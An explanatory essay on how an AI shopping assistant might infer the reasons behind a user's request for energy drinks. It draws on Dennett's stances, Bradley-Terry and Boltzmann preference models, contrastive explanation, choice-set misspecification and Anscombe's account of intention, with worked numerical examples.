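# Choosing a level of explanation when an AI assistant infers why a user wants something

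## One request, four explanations, and how preferences are learned

An AI assistant that acts on people's requests has to form a view of why they want what they ask for. A request leaves details open, such as how soon an item must arrive and what would do instead if the shop has run out, and the assistant fills those gaps by guessing the person's purpose. Philosophers have long studied what it takes to explain why a person wants or does something. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on the related problem of estimating what people want from what they say and choose, which machine-learning researchers call preference learning. Both bodies of work are relevant to the assistant's task because a single desire can have quite different kinds of explanation, and an assistant that settles on the wrong kind may do exactly what was asked and still be of little use.

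Suppose that at 11 p.m. a woman named Dana tells an assistant that can shop for her, "Order me a crate of energy drinks." This is her stated desire, meaning what she says she wants, in her own words. A psychological explanation of it cites what she believes, wants or values. Dana may have a report due in the morning and think caffeine will help her finish it. A social explanation cites norms, relationships, group position or the options a person's situation leaves open. Her team may share the drinks at late sessions, where anyone who abstains stands out. A biological explanation cites bodily states, drives, brain systems or evolved functions. Dana may be short of sleep and in caffeine withdrawal. A mechanical explanation cites a process that one can describe without mentioning aims, such as a habit that a cue sets off or a default in an interface. The shop's monthly reorder prompt may have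 just appeared on her phone, and she may be responding as she does every month.

The level of an explanation is the kind of fact it cites. "Level" does not imply a ranking here, so a biological explanation is not automatically deeper or truer than a social one.

All four explanations are plausible. Stachyshyn, Wham and colleagues (2021) surveyed 317 students for *Motivations for Caffeine Consumption in New Zealand Tertiary Students*. Among the energy-drink users, 90.6% agreed that they drank them "for energy" and 89.1% "to stay awake". The same team reported in *Caffeine Consumption Habits of New Zealand Tertiary Students* that about half of the caffeine users had felt at least one withdrawal symptom after stopping, most often marked tiredness. *Knowledge, Consumption Pattern, and Adverse Effects of Energy Drinks among Asian Population*, a study from Malaysia, reviews Saudi research in which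 most student users drank energy drinks to keep their friends company. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence from animal learning, neuroscience and other fields that cues such as a place, a time of day or the previous step in a sequence can set off a habit directly.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations agree about what Dana has just said and disagree about nearly everything she will want next.

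| Explanation | What else she probably wants | What would end the want | A helpful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Caffeine within the hour; a finished report | Finishing the report | Find a shop that is open now, or help with the report |
| Social | The team's usual brand, in time for the next session | The team switching to something else | Order enough to share, for the right date |
| Biological | Caffeine from any source; sleep | Rest, and the end of withdrawal | Order a small amount and offer a plan for cutting down |
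| Mechanical | Probably nothing further | The prompt no longer appearing | Ask whether last month's crate is empty before ordering |

The crate fits the psychological explanation rather badly. Unless the shop delivers at night, it will arrive after the report is due, so an assistant that accepts this explanation has a reason to do something other than place the order. Which substitutes would work also depends on the explanation. Strong coffee would help Dana if she is tired or has a deadline, but it would do little if she wants to hold the same can as her colleagues. In that case, a caffeine-free version might work well.

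The biological explanation also leads to a prediction about the following night. Caffeine works by blocking adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and that researchers associate with growing pressure to sleep. In a randomised trial, *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep*, Gardiner, Weakley and colleagues (2024) gave 23 men either a placebo or one dose of caffeine 12, 8 or 4 hours before bedtime. A dose of 100 mg, roughly a cup of coffee, had no significant effect on sleep. A dose of 400 mg delayed sleep even when the men took it 12 hours before bed, but they rated their sleep as significantly worse only when they took it 4 hours before. Gardiner and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which poor sleep leads to caffeine and caffeine to poor sleep. If Dana is in that cycle, filling tonight's order makes another order tomorrow more likely. She may not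 be able to tell the assistant this, because she may not notice how caffeine affects her sleep. The trial covered only healthy young men with moderate caffeine habits, so the doses may not apply exactly to her.

### Why more than one can be true

These four explanations can all be true at once, so the assistant can't simply look for the correct one. Dana can have a deadline, teammates who drink the same thing, too little sleep and a monthly prompt, all on the same evening, and each can have contributed to her request.

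The New Zealand survey bears this out. Among coffee drinkers, 86.8% agreed that they drank it to stay awake and 83.0% that they drank it with friends, so at least about 70% agreed with both. The wording of a social explanation also matters. Of the students who drank caffeinated alcoholic drinks, 78.7% agreed that they did so because others were drinking them, while no more than 14.9% of the users of any product attributed their consumption to peer pressure. These are self-reports from a convenience sample. "Out of habit" was also on the list but was not among the seven most common reasons for any product. Habit was not necessarily rare, since people may not notice their habits.

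Researchers also find it hard to separate levels of explanation. Ji and Wood (2007) compared two competing accounts of repeated purchases, one in which people buy what they intend to buy and another in which a familiar setting triggers a practised response that needs no intention. By 2021, Wood and colleagues were arguing that such debates seldom settle on one account, and that researchers were more likely to make progress by studying when habits guide behaviour, when goals do, and how the two interact. In focus groups for *Energy drinks consumption and perceptions among University Students in Beirut, Lebanon*, students also mentioned individual, interpersonal and environmental influences together, including expected benefits, friends and advertising.

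The facts about Dana do not by themselves settle which of several true explanations the assistant should act on tonight, or which it should learn from. A deadline may be the right explanation to act on at 11 p.m. but a poor one to store as a lasting fact about what Dana likes. The choice also depends heavily on which alternative the request is being compared with, since the reason Dana wants a crate rather than a single can may not explain why Dana wants energy drinks rather than coffee.

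### Dennett's three stances

The best-known philosophical account of describing one thing in several ways comes from Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. Using the physical stance means working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Using the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that each part will do its job. Using the intentional stance means treating the machine as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its position and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals best. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Anyone can use the design stance to predict when the clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting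 what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance.

Only the psychological level closely matches one of Dennett's stances, since psychological explanation is the intentional stance applied to Dana. Biological explanation mostly resembles the design stance, which Dennett extends to hearts and kidneys. For example, sleepiness is a signal with a function, and caffeine interferes with that signal.

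The scheme fits mechanical explanations less well. Nobody predicts a monthly reorder from the laws of physics. Describing Dana's behavior as "when the prompt appears, she taps yes" is a middle level of explanation that leaves out both the physics and her purpose. Somebody at the shop also designed the prompt to sell more drinks. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) argues that Dennett's design stance is two stances. The teleological design stance assigns functions to parts without assuming a designer. The intentional designer stance adds a rational agent who gave the parts those functions for their own reasons. Dana's sleepiness calls for the teleological version. Explaining why the prompt appears in a particular week requires the intentional designer version, because the answer depends on what the retailer wants. A mechanical explanation of Dana's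 behavior can therefore involve the retailer's purposes rather than hers.

Social explanation has no stance of its own. A norm consists largely of what other people expect and would disapprove of, so explaining it means taking the intentional stance towards the whole team at once. Some social facts do not fit this description because they do not depend on what anyone believes. For example, Dana's options are limited if the only shop open near her office at night sells energy drinks but no coffee.

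Dennett offers an assistant an attitude to choosing more than a sorting scheme. He held that choosing a stance is pragmatic, and that one person can use all three without contradiction, taking the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. *True Believers* adds that choosing a stance this way does not make the patterns it reveals any less real. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something objective. Similarly, a complete account of Dana's adenosine levels would leave out her deadline.

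Dennett observes that when someone behaves unexpectedly, people first revise their guess about what the person knows or wants, and only much later question whether the person is acting rationally. An assistant with the same default will mistake a habit for a strong liking. In work on AI alignment, Armstrong (2019) draws a related distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. The intentional stance is a tool for predicting people, but an assistant meant to serve them needs to know which preferences to satisfy, and a description that predicts behavior well may be a poor guide to that. For example, a system could predict Dana's monthly tap perfectly without having learned whether she is glad when the crate arrives.

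### From choices to numbers

Preference learning means using people's choices, ratings, words or behaviour to estimate what they want. All of these are more definite than the wants behind them. Language, for instance, often makes people specify more than they had in mind. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for baked beans and the reply is "How many?" Similarly, Dana may have said "crate" only because the shop sells drinks by the crate.

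The method's most prominent use is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer people favoured. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, uses two poems about an optimistic goldfish to show why people are asked to compare answers. There is no correct poem, and writing a good one is hard, but most readers can say which of the two they prefer.

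To turn such comparisons into something a computer can optimise, researchers assume a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Write r(A) for the number that belongs to option A. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when offered A and B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

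Suppose Dana picks energy drinks over coffee three times in four. The formula fits those choices with a reward gap of about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. Suppose she also picks coffee over tea two times in three, which gives a gap of 0.69. The gaps add up to 1.79, so the formula predicts that she would choose energy drinks over tea six times in seven, although nobody has offered her that pair. The method is useful because a modest number of comparisons yields predictions about many more. For language models, a neural network called the reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns the reward as a number. Developers adjust the network so that the formula gives the choices people made the highest possible probability.

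For more than two options the usual extension is the Boltzmann choice rule, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(A) = exp(β r(A)) / [sum of exp(β r(X)) over every option X]

The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Suppose energy drinks have a reward of 2, coffee 1 and going without 0. With β at 1, Dana takes the energy drinks about 67% of the time, coffee 24% and nothing 9%. With β at 3, she takes the energy drinks 95% of the time. With two options and β at 1, the rule is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Because β and the reward r appear only as a product, we cannot tell from choices alone whether Dana cares little which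 drink she gets or cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. The rule is also a common starting point for inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and desires that would make a person's behaviour sensible.

### What the numbers leave out

Neither formula has a term for why the person prefers A. Four versions of Dana, one for each explanation, could all pick energy drinks over coffee three times in four, and all would get the same gap of 1.10. Then the report might be handed in, the team might switch to tea, Dana might sleep well for a week over the holidays, or the shop might stop its reminders. Each event should change one version's behaviour far more than the others', but the fitted model would still predict 75% for all four.

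Lambert makes the same complaint about RLHF in practice. The single number combines the qualities of the answer with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface in which they made the comparison. One early scale had eight points and no way to record a tie, so annotators who saw no difference still had to choose a side, and their choice was recorded as a preference. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, adds biology to the list of influences and notes that preferences drift as people label one example after another. Between them, the two texts name all four levels, which are combined in one number. It is also not obvious why the arithmetic works as well as it does. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model came from matching players in games,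 where every player meets many opponents, while in language-model training people compare only a small fraction of the possible answers. Their analysis of how fast the estimates converge addresses whether the numbers are accurate, not the reasons behind them.

The reward model r can also take the circumstances as an input, just as it already takes the prompt in RLHF. With enough data on the deadline, the team, last night's sleep and the reorder reminder, it could learn that one person's want disappears with the deadline and another's with the reminder. But this requires evenings on which those circumstances vary separately, and Dana's probably do not. When she has a report due, she also has late team sessions and short nights. If the reminder comes at the end of the month, when reports fall due, her order history will look the same under all four explanations.

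## Which "why" is being asked: contrasts and alternatives

Part of the difficulty in explaining Dana's request is that the question "Why does Dana want energy drinks?" doesn't specify what she might have wanted instead, and different alternatives call for different answers. Alan Garfinkel made this point in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anyone rather than living honestly.

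In a question of the form "why this rather than that?", the alternative is called the foil, and an explanation that answers the question is contrastive. Speakers often indicate the foil only by stressing a word. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis gives the example of asking why he *flew* to Brisbane. The stress shows that the question is about how he traveled, not his reasons for going, so the right answer is that he had too little time to take the train. In the 1970s, the philosopher Fred Dretske prompted a good deal of research on stress in causal claims. Hitchcock notes in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* that this research had almost no contact with the research on stress in why-questions that followed van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980).

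Van Fraassen considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the alternative is that somebody else ate it. If it is on "apple", the alternative is that he ate some other fruit in the garden, and if it is on "eat", the alternative might be that he handed the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than returning it, but not why he chose an apple over another fruit. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. A good answer gives information that favours what happened over the other members of the class, but sometimes no such information exists. A mother may ask why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, a disease that only people with advanced untreated syphilis develop. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club had it too, that answer doesn't explain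 why he, of all the members, developed paresis.

An explanation also depends on the kind of factor the questioner is interested in, which van Fraassen calls a relevance relation. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. Normally a good answer would be that they are expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he needs to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb through it. The foil in both cases is the light being off, but the first answer is psychological and the second is mechanical. Van Fraassen concludes that even an omniscient being would have no explanations unless it had particular interests. Similarly, gathering more facts about Dana will not settle why she wants the drinks until the assistant has some purpose in asking.

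### What counts as a difference

For Lewis, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. When the question names an alternative, or foil, the answer should leave out anything that would also have been in the alternative's history. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him there. His liking for places with good friends was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

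Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives a counterexample to this proposal in which Oxford also invites Lewis. The Monash invitation is still a cause of his going to Monash, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

Lipton's repair is the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. An invitation from Oxford would be the counterpart of the one from Monash, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford didn't send one. The idea resembles a controlled experiment, in which a researcher looks for the one relevant difference between two cases. In Dana's case, a need for caffeine fails the condition when the foil is coffee, because the same need would also explain an order for coffee. A team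 custom of sharing energy drinks meets it if the team has no similar custom with coffee.

Lipton's condition is too strict for many ordinary choices, as Sober argues in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*. Sutton may have robbed a bank rather than a candy store because he believed the bank had more money and he wanted as much as he could get. The same belief and desire explain why he robbed the bank and why he didn't rob the candy store, so neither causal history contains an event that the other lacks. Sober instead requires that the cited cause account for both the fact and the absence of the foil, and that it make the fact more probable than the foil. When someone chooses energy drinks over coffee, a taste for sweet, cold drinks meets this requirement, but a need for caffeine that either drink would satisfy does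 not. Since people usually weigh their options with a single set of beliefs and desires, Sober's version suits an assistant better than Lipton's.

### Whether every explanation has a foil

Garfinkel and van Fraassen held that all explanations are contrastive, even when nobody mentions an alternative. Sutton's exchange with the priest supports them, since the question seems to have no single answer until someone supplies the foil. A stronger argument comes from an example of Lipton's that Gijsbers (2011) defends in *Explanation and determination*. A preference for contemporary plays explains why someone went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why that person went out, since somebody who dislikes all plays could have the same preference. So one can explain "P rather than Q" without explaining P, and contrastive questions are not just plain questions joined together.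 On Gijsbers's account, the foil lets the explainer assume that one of the two things happened.

The best argument against contrastivism is that some questions seem to have no foil. A chemist may ask why a sample of copper burned green just to learn what produces a green flame, without any other colour in mind. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is the flame's not being green. But Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, finds this reply unsatisfactory because its only purpose seems to be to save the theory. Shan also reports Michael Strevens's argument that the reply makes matters worse. Asking why P happened rather than not happening can't be the same as asking why P happened, because only the first question requires an account of why the alternative failed to occur.

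One compromise is to treat each contrastive explanation as part of a full explanation, which would list everything that made a difference. Shan objects that the category of full explanations is empty, because nobody ever has one in this sense.

The contrastivists have the better case about preferences, because a preference is a ranking of alternatives. An assistant needs only the weaker point that "energy drinks rather than coffee" and "tonight rather than tomorrow" can have different explanations, whether or not the contrastivists are also right about copper flames.

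### Changing the foil for Dana

The table shows how the foil affects which explanations of Dana's request remain available.

| Foil | What doesn't explain the contrast | What might |
|---|---|---|
| Rather than coffee | Tiredness, withdrawal or the deadline, since coffee would also help | The team's custom (social); a taste for sweet, cold drinks (psychological) |
| Rather than tomorrow | Her tastes and the team's usual drink, which will be the same tomorrow | The report due in the morning (psychological); tonight's reminder (mechanical); a bad night's sleep (biological) |
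| Rather than what people elsewhere drink | Tiredness and deadlines, which are common everywhere | Local custom, or what the shops near her office sell (social) |
| Rather than another brand | A need for caffeine, which most brands would meet | The reminder's preset order (mechanical); the brand the team shares (social) |

The comparison with people elsewhere differs from the others because both things can happen. Dana can order energy drinks while people in another city drink tea. Gijsbers calls this a contrast of parallels and argues that it involves two explanations, one for each case, which apply the same generalisation. If people mostly drink what their colleagues drink, that would explain both Dana's energy drinks and the tea. An assistant can't establish that explanation from Dana's order history alone, because it also needs to know what other people and their colleagues drink.

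Explanations at different levels often stop seeming to compete once their foils are explicit. In Lipton's example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries that had a drought. These explanations are compatible. Likewise, "she has a report due" and "her team drinks them" do not compete if the first explains the timing of the order and the second explains the choice of drink.

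But the table also shows that a single foil can leave explanations at several levels possible. The report, the reminder and a bad night's sleep all distinguish tonight from tomorrow. Lipton acknowledges that his account doesn't resolve cases with several differences, including those in which the differences favor opposite outcomes. Choosing a foil can't settle whether Dana would have ordered tonight without the reminder, which is a question of fact. If the report and the reminder both contributed, we still have to choose which to cite, as in the porch light example. The shop's marketing department would want to know about the reminder, while the report would probably be more useful to an assistant trying to get Dana through the night. How much detail to include about either cause is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as proportionality.

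The question of why someone chose one option over another may also have no answer. Lewis points out that a chance event has causes, but that we can't explain why it turned out one way rather than the other. If two brands look equally good to Dana and she takes one at random, an assistant that insists on explaining why she chose that brand over the other will invent a preference.

The assistant also has to choose the foil, because Dana made a request and did not ask why she made it. Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke suggests how. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of them might only stop the car. An owner who asks why the car is smoking rather than running normally is far more likely to learn what to repair. Similarly, an assistant can take its foils from the other things it might do. If the shop has run out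 of energy drinks and the assistant is considering coffee, it needs to know why Dana wants energy drinks rather than coffee. If nobody can deliver until the morning, it needs to know why she wants them tonight. The choice between levels therefore depends partly on which action the assistant is considering and partly on evidence about what motivated her.

### Choice sets as contrast classes

In preference learning, the set of available options works like a contrast class. The Boltzmann choice rule calculates the probability of a choice using a sum over every option, so the same choice is evidence for different wants when the options are different.

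Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made this the basis of a general method for learning from human behaviour. They treat almost anything a person does as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Applying the method takes two ingredients. The choice set contains what the person could have done, and the grounding function translates each option into something that has a reward, such as a course of action by a robot. The learner then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

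P(H given the choice) ∝ P(the choice given H and the choice set) × P(H)

Here H is a hypothesis about what the person wants, P(H) is its probability before the choice, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For example, when someone switches off a robot, the choice set consists of switching it off and doing nothing. The grounding function maps switching it off to the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing to the robot carrying on. The robot can therefore infer that the person would rather it stop than do what it was about to do.

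The method also covers requests in words, which matter most for Dana's assistant. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues observe that someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The choice set includes the things a person could have said. Dana could have asked for "something with caffeine" but asked for energy drinks, so the assistant has some reason to think she wants something besides caffeine, unless she named the first product that came to mind.

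Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, examines cases where people do not choose rationally, such as temptation, where they act against what they would want on reflection. A learner that models a tempted person as rational cannot recover what the person wanted before the temptation arose. But it can learn this by having the person compare whole menus, because someone who expects to be tempted may prefer a menu without the tempting item. For example, Dana might take an energy drink whenever there is one in the fridge and still prefer a fridge with none in it.

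### A worked example

Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about Dana. Under H1, she wants caffeine, so an energy drink, coffee and juice are worth 2, 2 and 0 to her. Under H2, she wants a sweet, cold drink, so the same three drinks are worth 2, 0 and 1. The assistant initially considers the hypotheses equally likely, and β in the Boltzmann rule is 1.

First, Dana picks an energy drink when the only alternative is juice. Under H1, this choice has a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. Under H2, it has a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. Since the hypotheses started out equally likely, the probability of H1 is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.73), or about 0.55, so the choice is slight evidence that she wants caffeine.

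Now suppose the alternative is coffee. Under H1 the two drinks are worth the same, so the probability that she picks the energy drink is 0.5. Under H2 it is about 0.88. The probability of H1 falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.88), or about 0.36. Dana has picked the same drink both times, but the evidence now favours H2, a taste for something sweet and cold. This agrees with Sober's condition, because wanting caffeine doesn't make an energy drink more probable than coffee and so can't explain why she chose one over the other. H1 still has a probability of 0.36 because she may have wanted caffeine and picked at random between two equally good sources.

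The assistant learns little from either choice, because Dana's favourite includes the energy drink under both hypotheses. It would learn more by asking what she would take if the shop had no energy drinks. If she says coffee, the probability of H1 rises to about 0.77, and if she says juice, it falls to about 0.14. Jeon and colleagues' general rule for choosing such questions is to ask for whatever feedback the learner expects to be most informative. In their experiments, demonstrations of the desired behaviour were most informative at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons between two options became more informative later.

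### When the assistant assumes the wrong alternatives

These calculations depend on knowing what Dana was choosing between. Suppose the office coffee machine was broken, so she chose between an energy drink and juice. The correct probability of H1 is then 0.55. An assistant that assumes coffee was also available will put it at 0.41 and wrongly conclude that H1 is less likely than the alternative.

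*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors of this kind. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet, which holds more peanuts, will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

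To measure the effects, the researchers simulated people and robots in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with a goal in one corner and varying amounts of lava along the way. The simulated person's reward function weighted reaching the goal, touching lava and each step taken, and the person demonstrated the best route from a limited choice set. The robot knew the value of the goal and inferred the other two weights twice, once assuming the person's actual choice set and once assuming a wrong one. The researchers then compared the routes the robot would take after each inference. They call the loss in true reward from using the wrong set "regret", and negative regret means the error helped.

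They sorted the errors by whether the robot's set was smaller than the person's, larger, or partly overlapping with it, and by whether the person could have demonstrated the best route in either set. Each class had 24 trials.

| Robot's assumed set | Could the person demonstrate the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than the person's | Yes | −0.04 |
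| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than the person's | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often did no harm to the robot's behaviour. The first two averages mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, provided the person would pick the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

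The last class was far worse, with regret as high as 24.7 in one trial. In this class, the person may have only bad routes to choose from and pick the least bad, while every other route in the set the robot assumes they had is better. The person's best option is then the worst in the robot's set. In one example, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth. Even a small mistake about the alternatives can cause regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and regret was 0.666.

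Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the worst class of error less likely. But their results come from small artificial grids and mostly random choice sets, and the advice is riskier for shopping than it looks from the averages. The peanut robot went wrong because it assumed too large a set. A larger set normally gives some protection because it contains everything the person could have chosen, including something worse than what they chose, but it doesn't give that protection when the person noticed only one option.

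Dana's monthly reminder puts her in nearly the same position as the shopper. When it appears, she can tap yes or dismiss it. An assistant that treats everything in the shop as her choice set will conclude that she prefers this brand to dozens of others. But the tap shows at most that she would rather have the crate than dismiss the reminder. The researchers also propose that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. Dana's assistant could simply ask whether she had considered anything else.

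## Reasons the user can give: Anscombe's question "Why?"

The assistant could also ask Dana why she wants the drinks, but not every true answer would reveal her goal. She could say "because the reminder came up" or "because I have a report to finish," and only the second answer names something she is trying to achieve. The classic attempt to mark this difference is *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in a special sense, where a positive answer gives the person's reason for acting.

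*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) illustrates three senses of "why?" If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and a friend asks why, "that's what the sign said" gives evidence. "We blew a fuse" gives the cause of the lights going out in a house. "He needed more coffee" gives a man's reason for walking out of a lecture. Philosophers now call a reason of this last kind a motivating reason, the consideration in light of which a person wants or does something.

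To identify her sense of "Why?", Anscombe sorted people's answers by whether the person answering accepts or rejects the question. She couldn't define it as the sense used to ask for reasons, because acting for a reason was what she wanted to explain. She asked the question first about actions and later about wants, but only wants that lead people to do something. Dana's want qualifies, since asking an assistant for something is a way of trying to get it.

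### Answers that reject the question

A person can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh describes someone who sprays a lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. If a neighbour asks why they are spraying grass killer on the grass, they can only reply, "This is grass killer?" But if the neighbour asks why they are spraying the lawn, they can say that they want to kill the weeds. So the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

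This happens often in shopping, because a single tap can do more than the customer notices. Suppose accepting the monthly reminder also renews a subscription. Dana may have a reason for ordering a crate but none for subscribing, because she doesn't know she is doing so. An assistant that records "wants a subscription" has described her action correctly but got her desire wrong. It needs to ask about the request under a description she would recognise.

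People also reject the question when what happened was involuntary. Anscombe's example is the jerk the whole body sometimes gives as a person falls asleep. We know without looking that we jerked, but we had no reason to. Similarly, Dana can answer "Why are you sleepy?" only with a cause, but can answer "Why do you want something for it?" with a reason.

The third way to reject the question is to give a cause instead of a reason. Suppose someone knocks a cup off a table and explains that they jumped because they thought they saw a face at the window. They know what they did and what caused it, but they had no reason to do it. Anscombe calls the apparent face a mental cause, which is anything the person would mention if asked what they saw, heard, felt or thought that led up to the action. Despite the name, a mental cause can be an event outside the mind, such as a knock at the door or the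 buzz of Dana's phone.

### Mental causes and motives

Anscombe contrasts mental causes with motives. Some motives are backward-looking, such as revenge, gratitude, pity and remorse. "He killed my brother" can be a reason for killing a man, rather than just a mental cause, because the avenger thinks of the past event as bad and of his own act as doing harm in return. Jumping at the face at the window involves no such thoughts. If Dana said, "Sam bought the last crate," she would be giving a backward-looking motive, provided she sees Sam's purchase as a favour and her own as returning it.

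Other motives are interpretative. Someone who says they acted out of friendship or love of the truth is asking us to see the action in a certain light. Dana might say she is buying the drinks out of loyalty to her team. She might also give a further intention, a future result that the action is meant to bring about, such as a finished report.

Which of these reasons she gives affects how the assistant can help. If Dana wants to finish the report, anything that gets it finished will help. If she is repaying Sam, a coffee for herself is useless and a single can is probably too little, but buying Sam lunch might do. In that case, her want would end once she had returned the favour, whether or not the report was done.

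Anscombe admits that the distinction between a reason and a mental cause isn't always sharp. "I put it down because he told me to" could be either. She suggests that "cause" is the more natural word when the action is a mere response, and "reason" when the person dwells on the significance of what they are responding to. "Because the reminder came up" is another borderline case. Dana may have tapped yes much as people reach for a ringing phone, or she may have taken the reminder as a sign that last month's crate was nearly empty. The assistant could test this by telling her that, by its count, half the crate is left. If she then loses interest in the order, the reminder probably gave her a reason.

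### "For no particular reason"

Some people who are asked why they did something accept the question but have no reason to give. They say "I was just doodling" or "I just thought I would." Anscombe holds that the question still applies to what they did, just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket still applies when the answer is "None."

In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien argues that this comparison fails. "Why did you steal the tarts?" assumes that the person stole them, so "I didn't steal the tarts" corrects the question instead of answering it. O'Brien thinks that "No reason" also corrects the question, because the absence of a reason isn't a reason, whereas zero is an amount of money. If a woman drums her fingers idly but intentionally, anyone who asks for her reason falsely assumes that she has one, so the question does not apply to some intentional actions.

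O'Brien considers two ways to defend the claim that the question "Why?" applies to every intentional action. The first is that the question might apply whenever it draws on the special knowledge people have of what they are doing and what for. The woman who says "No reason" shows that she has this knowledge, unlike someone who hadn't noticed that her fingers were moving. O'Brien replies that this knowledge would then distinguish intentional action, and the question would add nothing to the account. The second is to limit the claim to paradigm cases of intentional action. O'Brien answers that adults with sophisticated capacities usually act for reasons. This explains why acting for a reason seems typical, but it doesn't show that idle drumming is defective as an action. Anscombe also argued that there would be no such thing as intentional action if people only ever answered "no particular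 reason". That may be right, but it doesn't follow that the question applies in every case.

O'Brien's argument is persuasive as a criticism of a definition, but it does little to undermine the assistant's use of the question. The assistant uses it to find out whether Dana has a purpose it could serve. If she says "No reason, I just thought I would," the assistant has learned that she has no such purpose, whether her words count as an answer or a correction.

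According to Anscombe, "I don't know why I did it" suits actions that seem to call for a special reason when the person can find none. The question "Why?" both applies to such actions and doesn't. She allows that the action may have a cause the person doesn't know, but denies that it may have a *reason* they don't know, even if a psychoanalyst later persuades them to accept one. If Dana can't say why she ordered three crates, the assistant should not supply a purpose for her.

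### From means to end

When there is a reason, we can usually ask "Why?" again. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down to pump water from a source he knows someone has contaminated. Asked "Why?" repeatedly, he could answer that he is working a pump, then that he is refilling a house's water supply, and finally that he is poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions, and each answer gives the intention with which he does what the previous description reports. Asking "How?" reverses the order, since he is poisoning them by refilling the supply, and refilling it by pumping.

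Many true descriptions of what the man is doing don't belong in the series. He makes the pump click and casts a shadow with his arm, but he isn't moving his arm in order to do either. Knowing about an effect isn't enough to put it in the series. If he knew about the poison and pumped only because it was his job, poisoning the household would not be his purpose, although Anscombe denies that he could make this true just by saying so. Similarly, Dana may know that the drinks will keep her up until four without wanting to stay up that late.

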